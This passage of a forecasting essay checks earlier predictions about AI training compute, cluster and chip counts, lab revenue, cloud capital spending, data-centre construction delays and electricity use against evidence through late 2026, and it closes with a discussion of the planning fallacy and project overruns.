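OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives neither the training compute nor the length of the run, so outsiders have to estimate the compute. Each of Astra's GPUs can perform up to about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and about twice as many in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. Even for exactly 100,000 GPUs, reasonable assumptions give estimates that differ by a factor of five.

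| Length of run | Share of top speed achieved | Arithmetic | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30% | 16-bit | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 90 days | 40% | 16-bit | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 180 days | 40% | 16-bit | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 180 days | 40% | 8-bit | 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, guesses in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took a similar amount of compute, about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the largest runs of 2026 were near 10²⁷ FLOP, they were a third to a sixth of the size implied by Epoch's trend. Astra is on trend only under the most generous assumptions.

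### Why the largest runs stalled

The main reason was that developers found a way to improve their models with less computing. In pre-training, a model learns from a vast amount of text, and in post-training, developers refine its behaviour and skills. Until 2024 most developers used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training. Then they learned to train models to reason step by step, which made extra post-training far more useful.

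Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the saving with round numbers. A company could spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on old-style post-training, or get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with the new methods. OpenAI was also in a hurry. Josh You of Epoch says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, "a big disaster" from the company's point of view.

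Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing, including experiments, in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Measuring progress by the largest single training run would have shown a slowdown in 2025 despite this increase.

Epoch also predicted in that September 2025 article that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It argued that post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of total training compute, and companies would then have to make their whole runs bigger again. If OpenAI's description of Astra is accurate, the forecast came true within a year.

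People who forecast training compute from the names of future models would have been badly wrong. OpenAI had previously increased compute about a hundredfold with each whole version number, which would have put GPT-6 at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If Astra used 10²⁷ FLOP, it used about 50 times as much as GPT-4, less than the usual increase for one version number.

A second Epoch projection, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), is harder to grade. It used trends in investment, chip prices and the number of models released to project about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, or 10 under more cautious assumptions and 80 under more aggressive ones. Companies seldom publish their training compute, and the count treats several products built on the same base model as one. Nesov thinks that GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.1 probably shared a base, for example. If outsiders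 misjudge a few of these groupings, the count could change a lot.

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. A company can't keep lengthening its runs without releasing out-of-date models, so Epoch thinks growth may slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

### The size of the largest clusters

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* projected that the largest training cluster in 2026 would have about one million H100-equivalents, use one gigawatt of power and cost tens of billions of dollars. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023. He multiplied the size of the largest cluster by ten every two years to get these projections.

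Epoch estimates the size of real sites from satellite images and permits. It has published detailed figures for the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. That site was for a time the largest known.

| | Aschenbrenner's cluster for 2026 | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | About 1 million H100-equivalents | About 700,000 H100-equivalents |
| Electrical power | About 1 GW | About 1.1 GW |
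| Cost | Tens of billions of dollars | $35 billion |

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is now larger, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch also found that the record for computing at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when Colossus 1 opened with about 100,000 H100s. At that rate the record would have passed one million H100s' worth around July 2026, so Aschenbrenner was right to within a few months. The record for electrical power has doubled only every ten months, which implies that computing per watt at the largest sites has improved by about 40% a year, mostly because of better chips.

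The table was less accurate as a forecast of training. Aschenbrenner assumed that a company would use the whole cluster for one model. Astra's 100,000 GPUs were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, a quarter of what he projected. Companies now use much of their capacity to run experiments and serve customers. According to PC Gamer, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that 400,000 GPUs would come online for OpenAI next. If OpenAI used them all in one training run, that run would use the equivalent of about a million H100s.

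### Executives' chip counts

In July 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI would have "well over 1 million GPUs" online by the end of December. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s by then, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. This makes his claim plausible but doesn't confirm it, because he counted chips of any kind rather than H100 equivalents. If OpenAI's average chip was as powerful as 1.5 H100s, the company had about 1.16 million chips, but if the average was two H100s, it had 870,000.

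Musk made a more ambitious announcement two days later. He said that xAI had 230,000 GPUs running, including 30,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, and that the first batch of 550,000 newer chips for Colossus 2 would "start going online in a few weeks". The existing chips were equivalent to about 275,000 H100s, and the full batch would add the equivalent of about 1.4 million more. Epoch estimates that xAI had the equivalent of 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025, which suggests that about a quarter of the batch was running after five months. Musk had given a date only for the start, so he did not miss a deadline, but a reader who expected all 550,000 chips within weeks would have been badly misled.

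Musk also set a goal of 50 million H100-equivalents within five years. To get there by mid-2030 from 615,000 at the end of 2025, the total would have to multiply by about 2.6 each year. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so that rate is not outlandish, but it is much harder to sustain from a larger base. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has since begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google, so Musk could meet his target without needing most of the chips for his own models.

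Counts in gigawatts are just as ambiguous. In an interview quoted by a commenter on Nesov's post, the analyst Dylan Patel expected Anthropic to have five or six gigawatts by the end of 2026, including capacity that cloud companies use to serve its models to their own customers. He also gave a figure of more than two gigawatts, which Nesov thinks covers only the computing Anthropic rents for itself.

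### Nvidia's dates and sales guidance

Nvidia announced its Blackwell chips in March 2024 and said they would arrive later that year. A design flaw delayed volume production by a few months. In August 2024, Nvidia told investors to expect several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in the quarter ending in January 2025. Actual revenue was higher, at $11 billion.

Nvidia's general sales guidance has been slightly low. For the quarter ending in October 2025, it forecast revenue of $54 billion and reported $57 billion. For the next quarter, it forecast $65 billion and reported about $68 billion. Nvidia gives this guidance when the quarter is already under way and it knows most of its orders, so this is far easier than predicting what AI will be able to do in three years.

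Nvidia's product dates are a poor guide to when new models will follow. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, came out 30 months after Nvidia announced the chips it used. Nvidia scheduled the next generation, Rubin, for the second half of 2026. If the same delay applies, models trained on very large Rubin clusters might not arrive until 2027 or later.

Counting Nvidia's chips is also no longer enough to estimate supply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google make its own AI chips, shipped about two million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026. That is more computing power than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025.

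### Running out of text

In October 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues warned in *Will we run out of data?* that AI developers would probably exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. They estimated that books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and similar sources contained roughly 5 to 17 trillion words of such text, then projected when the largest models would need more than that. They based this projection on both the past growth of training sets and the amount of text that would make best use of the available computing power. They expected lower-quality text to last until at least 2030.

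Training sets grew about as fast as the researchers expected. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on 36 trillion tokens (word fragments), or roughly 27 trillion words, which is above the top of the 2022 range. But a data shortage did not stop progress, because the line between high-quality and other text turned out to matter less than the researchers had assumed.

Villalobos and colleagues revised the forecast in 2024. Experiments had by then shown that carefully filtered web pages could train models as well as hand-picked sources did, and that developers could train a model on the same text several times with little loss in performance. The researchers therefore counted nearly all public human-written text, adjusted for quality and repetition, and estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens. They expected training sets to reach that size between 2026 and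 2032.

The need for text can be estimated from the training compute. For most language models

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it reads. Nesov's guess for a leading model of 2026 is 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and 1.3 trillion active parameters, so

D ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ / (6 × 1.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 170 trillion tokens

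That is a little over half the revised stock. If developers increase model size and training text in proportion, four times as much compute requires only twice as much text, so one more fourfold increase in compute could use up the rest.

Nesov likewise thinks that the models of 2026 have enough data but that shortages will begin in 2027. He expects that by 2028 a leading model would ideally train on 4.5 times as much text as is available. He suggests that developers could cover part of the gap by repeating text up to four or five times and by training a larger model on less data than would otherwise be ideal. Both remedies waste some computing power, so the shortage he describes would slow progress without stopping it.

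Developers have also made new data. Qwen3's training set included text generated by earlier Qwen models, and post-training relies heavily on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch pointed out that high-quality practice tasks could become scarce. It also noted that when a smaller model learns from text generated by a large one, it isn't clear whether the compute used to train the large model should count towards the smaller one.

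The 2022 paper was therefore nearly right about demand and wrong about supply. The newer version's forecast period has only just begun, so the absence of a shortage in 2026 doesn't refute it.

### Capital spending by the cloud companies

Forecasts of capital spending were too low for several years in a row. In December 2025, Goldman Sachs reported that analysts' average estimate for the largest cloud companies had implied growth of about 20% at the start of both 2024 and 2025. Actual growth was more than 50% in both years. The companies' own guidance for 2025 was also too low, though by less.

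| Company | Guidance for 2025, early that year | Actual spending in 2025 | Guidance for 2026, early that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $100 billion | About $131 billion | About $200 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | About $75 billion | About $91 billion | $175–185 billion |
| Meta | $60–65 billion | About $72 billion | $115–135 billion |

Together, the three companies spent about 24% more in 2025 than the midpoint of their guidance. Analysts then underestimated spending again for 2026. In December 2025, their average estimate for the whole group, which also includes Microsoft and Oracle, was $527 billion. Within about two months, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta alone had announced plans to spend roughly $505 billion. The accounts for 2026 are not complete, but Meta raised its planned spending slightly again in July, according to LionTree's *LT Weekly* (2026).

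Some of this money goes to warehouses and ordinary computing, but the companies' planned spending still very probably exceeds the roughly $500 billion that Aschenbrenner projected for worldwide AI investment in 2026.

Analysts probably assumed that growth would return to normal, a sensible default for a mature industry. But each cloud company had reason to fear losing customers to the others if it ran short of computing power. The companies were also deliberately cautious in their guidance, since investors are more likely to punish a company for missing a target than for revising it several times.

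The assumption that growth must slow may still prove right. In June, Epoch calculated that the five companies' combined capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell assets or draw on savings to keep increasing their spending. Investment in computing infrastructure had already reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter, double its earlier share. In August, Epoch found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for Anthropic, but Anthropic's fast-growing sales make it easier for it to borrow than for most companies.

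### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

The revenue projections that OpenAI and Anthropic gave investors were mostly too low, even though companies raising money have a reason to exaggerate. In documents it showed investors in 2024, OpenAI projected $11.6 billion of revenue for 2025, and it took in about $13 billion. In early 2025 it expected $29.4 billion for 2026. There are no public accounts to check that against, because OpenAI is still private and the year isn't over.

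Anthropic's revenue was much further from its projections. In October 2025 Reuters reported that the company was projecting annualised revenue of $20 billion for the end of 2026, or $26 billion in its best case. Fortune reported that, according to the company's November 2 filing, third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Multiplied by four, that is $68 billion, more than three times the base projection and well over twice the best case.

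The filing also shows how quickly the forecast went wrong. Revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, which implies roughly $4.8 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. The nine-month total is about $33 billion, close to the $34.5 billion that Anthropic's optimistic projection in early 2025 gave for all of 2027.

Independent forecasters underestimated revenue too, as respondents to the AI Digest survey did for 2025. *AI 2027* did better than most, projecting $55 billion of annualised revenue for its leading company in 2026, which Anthropic exceeded by the third quarter. Aschenbrenner's projection of $100 billion was too high for mid-2026, and *How did Leo do?* (2026), an evaluation of his essay, called it his clearest miss. A commenter replied that being wrong by less than a factor of two was not so bad. The growth rates support that, since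 Anthropic would reach $100 billion about six months after his date if it grew by another 47% in the fourth quarter.

These two companies are not a fair sample of those that made projections. People discuss Anthropic's forecasts because the company grew so quickly, while a start-up that missed its plan and closed would attract little attention. Still, Anthropic's case shows that revenue can be very hard to predict, even for a company that can see its own orders.

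### Anthropic's spending commitments

Anthropic's revenue rose, but the company was not reliably profitable. It had an operating profit in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, so it is a poor measure of how the business performed. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

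The filing also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At the third quarter's rate, which is close to $40 billion a year, Anthropic would take more than 22 years to spend that much. But its computing costs have been growing about fourfold a year. If annual spending starts at S and grows by a factor g each year, the total after T years is

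S(gᵀ − 1) / ln g

Starting from $40 billion a year, total spending would reach $895 billion in about two and a half years if the annual rate keeps quadrupling each year, or in about four years if it only doubles. The commitments are therefore reasonable for a company that expects several more years of very fast growth, but dangerous if it is wrong. They are better evidence of what Anthropic expects than a chief executive's remark, although contracts often leave some room to delay or renegotiate.

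OpenAI also plans to increase its spending on computing, to about $50 billion in 2026 by Epoch's estimate, roughly triple the amount for 2025.

### Spending more and getting less

Companies can spend more than planned in a year even when their data centres open late, because shortages can raise prices and some of the money goes to sites that will open in later years. The New Carlisle data centre cost about $32 billion per gigawatt, so a company planning to open two gigawatts in a year at that price would budget $64 billion. If shortages raised the price by 20% and only 1.6 gigawatts opened on time, that capacity would cost about $61 billion. If the company also paid $20 billion in advance for land, power equipment and chips at sites opening two years later, it would spend about $81 billion in total, 27% more than planned, and open 20% less capacity that year.

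A delay can raise costs, because a company whose new site is late may rent computing from someone else at a high price and order more equipment earlier to avoid the same problem next time. Rising chip prices also increase total spending without adding any computing power. But better chips can make up for some of the delay, since a site with less power than planned may still do as much computing as planned. The number of working chips is therefore a better guide to how much AI companies can train than capital spending, which is mainly evidence of what the companies expect to need later.

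## Do data centres and their power supply arrive on schedule?

Large AI data centres usually open a few months later than projected, and some fall years behind. But developers are building so many that they can open a record amount of capacity even in a year of frequent delays.

### From announcement to working chips

A developer can announce a data centre with little more than an option to buy some land. The developer then needs permits, electricity, money, equipment, a building and working chips. Many of these steps overlap, so the slowest one sets the opening date. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) wrote in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that the process can take more than four years from the purchase of the land. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the industry.

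| Step | How long it can take | Common causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Months to years | Pollution limits, zoning, local opposition |
| Grid connection | 7–10 years in several cities | Long queues, missing substations |
| On-site gas turbines | Orders from 2025 may arrive in 2028–2030 | Shortages, air permits, pipelines |
| Transformers and switchgear | Usually more than a year | Full order books |
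| Building | 12–18 months | Too few electricians and pipe fitters, bad weather |
| Installation and testing | About five months after the roof goes on | Late cooling equipment, faults |

The installation stage is easy to underestimate because the building already looks finished. In March 2025 DataOne, a developer with no record in the US, promised the cloud company Nebius 25 megawatts (MW) in New Jersey by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. The shell went up very quickly, but suppliers delivered late and the cooling took much longer. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that only about 25 MW was running in mid-December. The first 50 MW building took 10 or 11 months instead of four, which they still consider very fast for the industry.

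Some companies generate their own electricity to avoid waiting for the grid, but then they need fuel and more permits. Oracle chose this approach in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, for a site in Stargate, the $500 billion building programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The plan included two gas plants, each projected to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 Oracle switched to much cleaner fuel cells, but these also run on gas, and the state had already refused to let the site's gas pipeline cross state land.

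The New Mexico site was originally scheduled to be operating by the end of 2026. In June Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis forecast 2029. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reported that Oracle has since issued a force majeure notice, which can excuse a company from its obligations because of events outside its control. Oracle still says that it will keep to its schedule (정, *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, 2026).

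Developers can also run out of money. 정 reported that Anthropic might cancel a $45 billion contract with the British company Nscale if Nscale can't finance its data centre in West Virginia or deliver it on time.

### What a gigawatt can mean

"Announced", "under construction", "powered" and "in use" are different quantities, and a single site can have a different figure for each. The most advanced Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, had these in late April 2026:

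| Measure | What it covered | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Eight buildings | 1.2 GW |
| Built or under construction | The same eight, at different stages | 1.2 GW |
| Powered | A 200 MW substation and 360 MW of gas turbines | About 0.6 GW |
| Complete from the outside | Four buildings | About 0.6 GW |
| In use | Two buildings | About 0.3 GW |

Even specialists can confuse the last two. On April 17, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four buildings were operating. Five days later, an Oracle post implied that only two were, and Epoch corrected its estimate, as its *Changelog* records.

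Some gigawatt figures also cover only IT power, the electricity for chips and servers. Total facility power includes cooling and other equipment and is usually 20% to 40% higher. The Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, is a 1.4 GW campus measured by IT power and about 2 GW measured by total facility power.

Announced capacity is the least reliable of these quantities. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW of new connections, mostly for data centres, though the state's demand has never exceeded about 85 GW. Developers often pursue several sites at once to see which gets power and permits first, according to Latitude Media, so many of these requests are for projects that will never be built.

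MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) reports that 526 of 583 projects announced in 2025 had not started construction by June 2026. Most of them could still be on schedule, because permits, power and building typically take two to three years. The 149 projects announced in 2023 that had still not started by then are stronger evidence of delay.

### How much of the 2026 capacity will be late?

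The most widely quoted estimate comes from Sightline Climate (2026), an energy research company. In March it counted at least 16 GW of data centre capacity due to open worldwide in 2026, across about 140 projects. About 5 GW was under construction and 11 GW had only been announced. Sightline expected 30% to 50% of the capacity not to open that year, which would leave 8 to 11 GW on time. Its full list had 777 data centres of more than 50 MW, with a combined 190 GW.

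Sightline's founders announced the company's new name, Currence, in June (Zou and Taylor, in *The IPO boom is back, baby!*). The same figures appeared under that name in July, as Patrizio (2026) reported in Network World, so they are not independent confirmation.

Sightline's forecast of 8 to 11 GW is hard to reconcile with its other numbers. If a data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build, a project that had not broken ground by March could hardly open by December. Only the 5 GW under construction could then open on time, and nearly 70% of the capacity would be late. The forecast makes sense only if some developers build much faster than usual or Sightline missed a lot of construction.

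SemiAnalysis thinks Sightline missed a lot. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves in the US. They also objected to counting speculative projects as 2026 capacity. For example, the developer Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no work at the site. SemiAnalysis had never expected such projects to open in 2026, and its forecasts for the end of the year had changed by less than 5% in six months.

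SemiAnalysis has a commercial reason to criticise a competitor, but its objection is sound. Leaving out projects with unrealistic dates makes the industry look more punctual. Leaving them out is sensible when predicting the supply of computing power, but not when judging how far to trust announcements, because the excluded announcements are the ones that fail.

Estimates of how much capacity is due also vary. According to SemiAnalysis, Sightline's figure for the US is roughly 12 GW due in 2026. WireByte's *US Datacenter Capacity Delays Raise Concerns* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted 24 GW, half of it under construction. The share found to be late in one count can't be applied to the other.

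Data centre capacity grew rapidly in 2025 despite delays. Sightline Climate found that 26% of the capacity due that year was late. Latitude Media instead reported this as 26% of 110 projects, and the two measures would differ if large projects slip more often than small ones. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reports that nearly 6 GW still opened, a record. If half of the 16 GW due in 2026 is late, the remaining 8 GW will still be about a third more than what opened in 2025.

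Most troubled projects are delayed rather than cancelled. By March Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations. Its founders did predict in June that about half of all announced US capacity would never be built, but that total includes projects due many years from now.

### The satellite evidence and the companies' denials

The analytics group SynMax found in April that about 40% of US AI data-centre projects due in 2026 were at risk of running more than three months late. The Financial Times published the finding, and Tom's Hardware summarised it in *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. SynMax compares satellite images of building sites with the announced capacity and uses drones with thermal cameras to check whether finished buildings are giving off heat.

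OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy all said that their projects were on schedule, but whether they were depends on which schedule is used. Tom's Hardware described the whole ten-building Shackelford campus as due in the second half of 2026, whereas its developer, Vantage Data Centers, had promised only the first building by then. Finishing only that building in 2026 would therefore not be a delay. But SynMax thought that even the first building would more realistically be ready in 2027.

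### How 2026 has turned out so far

A full count for 2026 is not yet possible, but Epoch AI's records of individual sites give a good indication. They add up to about 4.5 GW of new IT power in 2025 and nearly 7 GW between January and early September 2026. Including cooling and other equipment, the 2026 figure is roughly 8 to 10 GW, already close to what Sightline's forecast implied for the whole year.

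This comparison is rough because Epoch AI follows a different set of sites from Sightline, and some of its dates may be when a satellite photographed a working building, not when the building opened. Its total also includes buildings that were due in 2025 and opened late. The total is good evidence that 2026 has been another record year, but it doesn't show what share of projects met their deadlines.

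Other news from the autumn was less encouraging. A regulatory research firm counted at least 47 large US projects that had been delayed, withdrawn or refused approval in 2026, according to 정. The Week reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may be completed in the near term, and noted that first-time developers accounted for almost half of the US pipeline.

Weak demand doesn't seem to be the main cause. The property firm CBRE reported that only 1.4% of data-centre space in the main markets was vacant in the first half of 2026 (Vincent, 2026).

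### How Epoch AI tracks a site

Epoch finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite searches, then looks for permits that give the number of buildings or backup generators. Its best visual evidence is cooling equipment, which usually stands outside the building because AI chips produce so much heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the calculation:

IT power = (cooling units × capacity of each unit) / cooling overhead

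Total facility power = IT power × peak overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the servers. The peak overhead is normally 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for others. At a Google site in Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers on one building and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

If Epoch knows how many chips a building holds, it can check the result against the power those chips would need. Each building at Abilene has 50,000 chips. At roughly 1.8 kilowatts per chip, plus 14% for other IT equipment, that comes to about 103 MW.

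Opening dates are harder to establish. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't in place. It expects its dates to be accurate to within six months, and its power estimates to within a factor of 1.4, about 80% of the time. Some Amazon buildings have no visible cooling, and Epoch once overestimated a Microsoft site's power at 1.5 GW because it misidentified the type of cooling. The database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30% to 79%.

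### Five sites, from first date to current state

| Site | Early date | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate, Abilene | First two buildings powered by mid-2025, the other six in mid-2026 | Six delivered by September 10, the last two probably running since November |
| Stargate, Shackelford | First building delivered in the second half of 2026 | Epoch expects the first building to operate in August 2027 |
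| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1 GW after 12 months of building, around February 2026 | Passed 1 GW by June 2026 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | Online in early 2026 | First phase running by April 2026, the full site expected in 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | First phase in January 2028, by Epoch's estimate | Same estimate |

**Abilene** is the best documented site. In March 2025, its developer, Crusoe, gave the dates shown in the table. The first 200 MW had power in September 2025, according to Cleanview, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the first two buildings were fully working by late December. Two more followed in May 2026. On September 10, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings but gave no date for the others.

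Epoch estimates that the last two buildings started around November 1, but has not observed this. In March, the eighth building looked about as complete as the third had looked seven months before it opened, so Epoch added seven months to the March date. If the estimate is right, Crusoe's second phase finished about four or five months late. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the site to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took the adjacent land instead.

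Vantage promised to deliver the first building at **Shackelford** to its tenant in late 2026, but the chips in it might not start work until months later. In April the building was getting its roof. The rest of the campus is much further off. Construction of the seventh building is due to start in November 2026 and finish in April 2028, according to filings with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation.

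xAI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1 GW of total power in 12 months, but Epoch's records suggest that it took about 16. That was still very fast compared with other sites, which Epoch found in 2025 were taking up to 3.6 years.

The first phase of **Fairwater** opened close to the date Microsoft gave in September 2025, when the building was nearly complete. The later phases have slipped further. In November 2025 Epoch expected the whole site to be running by September 2027, but it now expects May 2028. Microsoft had paused construction on the second phase in January 2025, so some of the risk of delay was already visible.

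It is too early to judge whether Hyperion is on schedule. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that it would grow to 5 GW over several years, which sets no deadline for the first phase.

### Epoch's own forecasts were too early

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed five sites that would probably reach 1 GW of total facility power in 2026. Epoch AI's later records mostly give IT power, so the third column adds 20% to 40% for cooling and other equipment.

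| Site | Epoch's 2025 forecast | Later evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | 0.8–0.9 GW by June | Not there by September |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Between October 2026 and January 2027 | 5–8 months |
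| Abilene (OpenAI) | July 2026 | November 2026, estimated | 4 months |

All five sites were late. Most of the delays were within the six months of error that Epoch allows for, but random errors should have made some sites early. If each site had been equally likely to beat or miss its date, the chance of all five being late would have been 1 in 32. Shared problems, such as a shortage of electricians, make that outcome more likely, but the forecasts still look systematically optimistic.

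Part of the delay at Prometheus comes from a change in what Epoch counted. In April 2026, it stopped counting six buildings after an industry expert said they were not for the AI cluster. If it had kept them, Epoch's estimate for the site might have passed 1 GW sooner.

### Why a short delay matters

Epoch AI found that the power of the largest data centre site doubles every ten months, with a 90% range of 8 to 13 months. It based this on six successive records of IT power, from 237 MW at a Google site in August 2024 to 946 MW at Colossus 2 in June 2026.

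When capacity grows this quickly, a short delay makes a large difference to the total on a given date. If everything arrives d months late, the shortfall is

1 − 2^(−d/10)

A four-month delay therefore leaves capacity about 24% below the forecast, even though every building eventually opens. A ten-month delay leaves it 50% below.

Epoch expects the next two records, at New Carlisle and Colossus 2, to be somewhat below the trend but within its margin of error. Three sites due in 2028 would each have only about half the power expected from the trend, and the gap will be wider if they open late. The shortfall could mean growth is about to slow, but Epoch considers it weak evidence because six records are a small sample.

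### Will data centres use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2026?

Electricity use over a year is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), and one gigawatt running constantly for a year uses 8.76 TWh.

In January 2024 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, wrote in *Electricity 2024* that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies could together use more than 1,000 TWh in 2026, up from about 460 TWh in 2022. The 2026 figure was near the top of the IEA's range of 620 to 1,050 TWh, and its central estimate was just over 800 TWh.

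The agency's later figures suggest much lower electricity use in 2026. Its April 2025 report, *Energy and AI*, estimated that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024 and projected about 945 TWh for 2030. Steady growth between the two would be roughly 15% a year and would give nearly 550 TWh in 2026.

A little over a third of the gap between 1,000 and 550 TWh arises because the later figures exclude cryptocurrencies, for which the earlier report included a projected 160 TWh or so in 2026. About 200 TWh more arises because 1,000 TWh was above the IEA's own central estimate.

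| Projection for 2026 | With cryptocurrencies | Without |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, top of the range | 1,050 TWh | About 890 TWh |
| January 2024, central estimate | About 800 TWh | About 640 TWh |
| Implied by the April 2025 report | About 710 TWh | About 550 TWh |

Compared like for like, the central estimate from 2024 was about 90 TWh higher than the later projection implies, and the top of the range was about 340 TWh higher. The figure of more than 1,000 TWh will almost certainly prove too high, but the IEA said only that use "could" reach it. Full measurements for 2026 will not be available until next year.

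Delays in building data centres explain little of the gap. If 8 GW due in 2026 slipped into 2027, and would otherwise have run at full power for half the year on average, the lost consumption would be 8 GW × 8.76 TWh per GW-year / 2, or about 35 TWh. Slower growth before 2025 and unused capacity probably matter more, since data centres rarely draw all the power they are built for.

Forecasters made a much larger mistake around 2000. In a 1999 Forbes article, Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity and that the digital economy could need half of the grid's output within a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the 8% figure was about eight times too high. Mills had assumed that a computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, but a typical computer and monitor used closer to 150. Later studies estimated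 that all US office, telephone and network equipment used about 3% of the country's electricity.

Efficiency then kept consumption low for years. Eric Masanet and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2020 that the amount of computing done in the world's data centres grew about sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%. Much of the saving came from moving work out of small, wasteful server rooms into large, efficient data centres. Companies can make that move only once, so electricity use is likely to follow computing more closely now.

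## Which forecasting errors recur, and what causes them?

Many bad AI forecasts repeat mistakes that psychologists and project researchers had already described in other fields. Some of these mistakes make predicted dates too early, others too late.

### Planning from the inside

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Kahneman's own team had made this error in the 1970s while writing a school course on decision-making. Its members all guessed that they would finish in one and a half to two and a half years. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

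Planners seem to imagine the steps of their own plan going well and to ignore how earlier plans turned out. In experiments published in 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. Armstrong and Sotala cited this work in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), where they wrote that managers are often good at estimating the length of projects they aren't directly involved in.

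Small risks of delay also add up. Suppose a data centre needs five things, such as a permit and a grid connection, and each has an independent 80% chance of being ready on time. The chance that all five will be ready on time is only about 33%. A manager who asks about each one will be told that it is probably on schedule, even though the whole project will probably be late.

The best-known figures on large projects come from the Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues analysed 5,392 IT projects and found that the overruns follow a power law, so extreme cases are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Percival, summarising Flyvbjerg's data, writes that every Olympic Games went over budget, as did 97% of nuclear power projects. Only 18% of IT projects went more than 50% over budget, but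 the average overrun among those projects was 453%. Even if all the other IT projects had come in exactly on budget, the average across all IT projects would have been about 82%.

Under a power law, the chance of an overrun larger than x falls in proportion to

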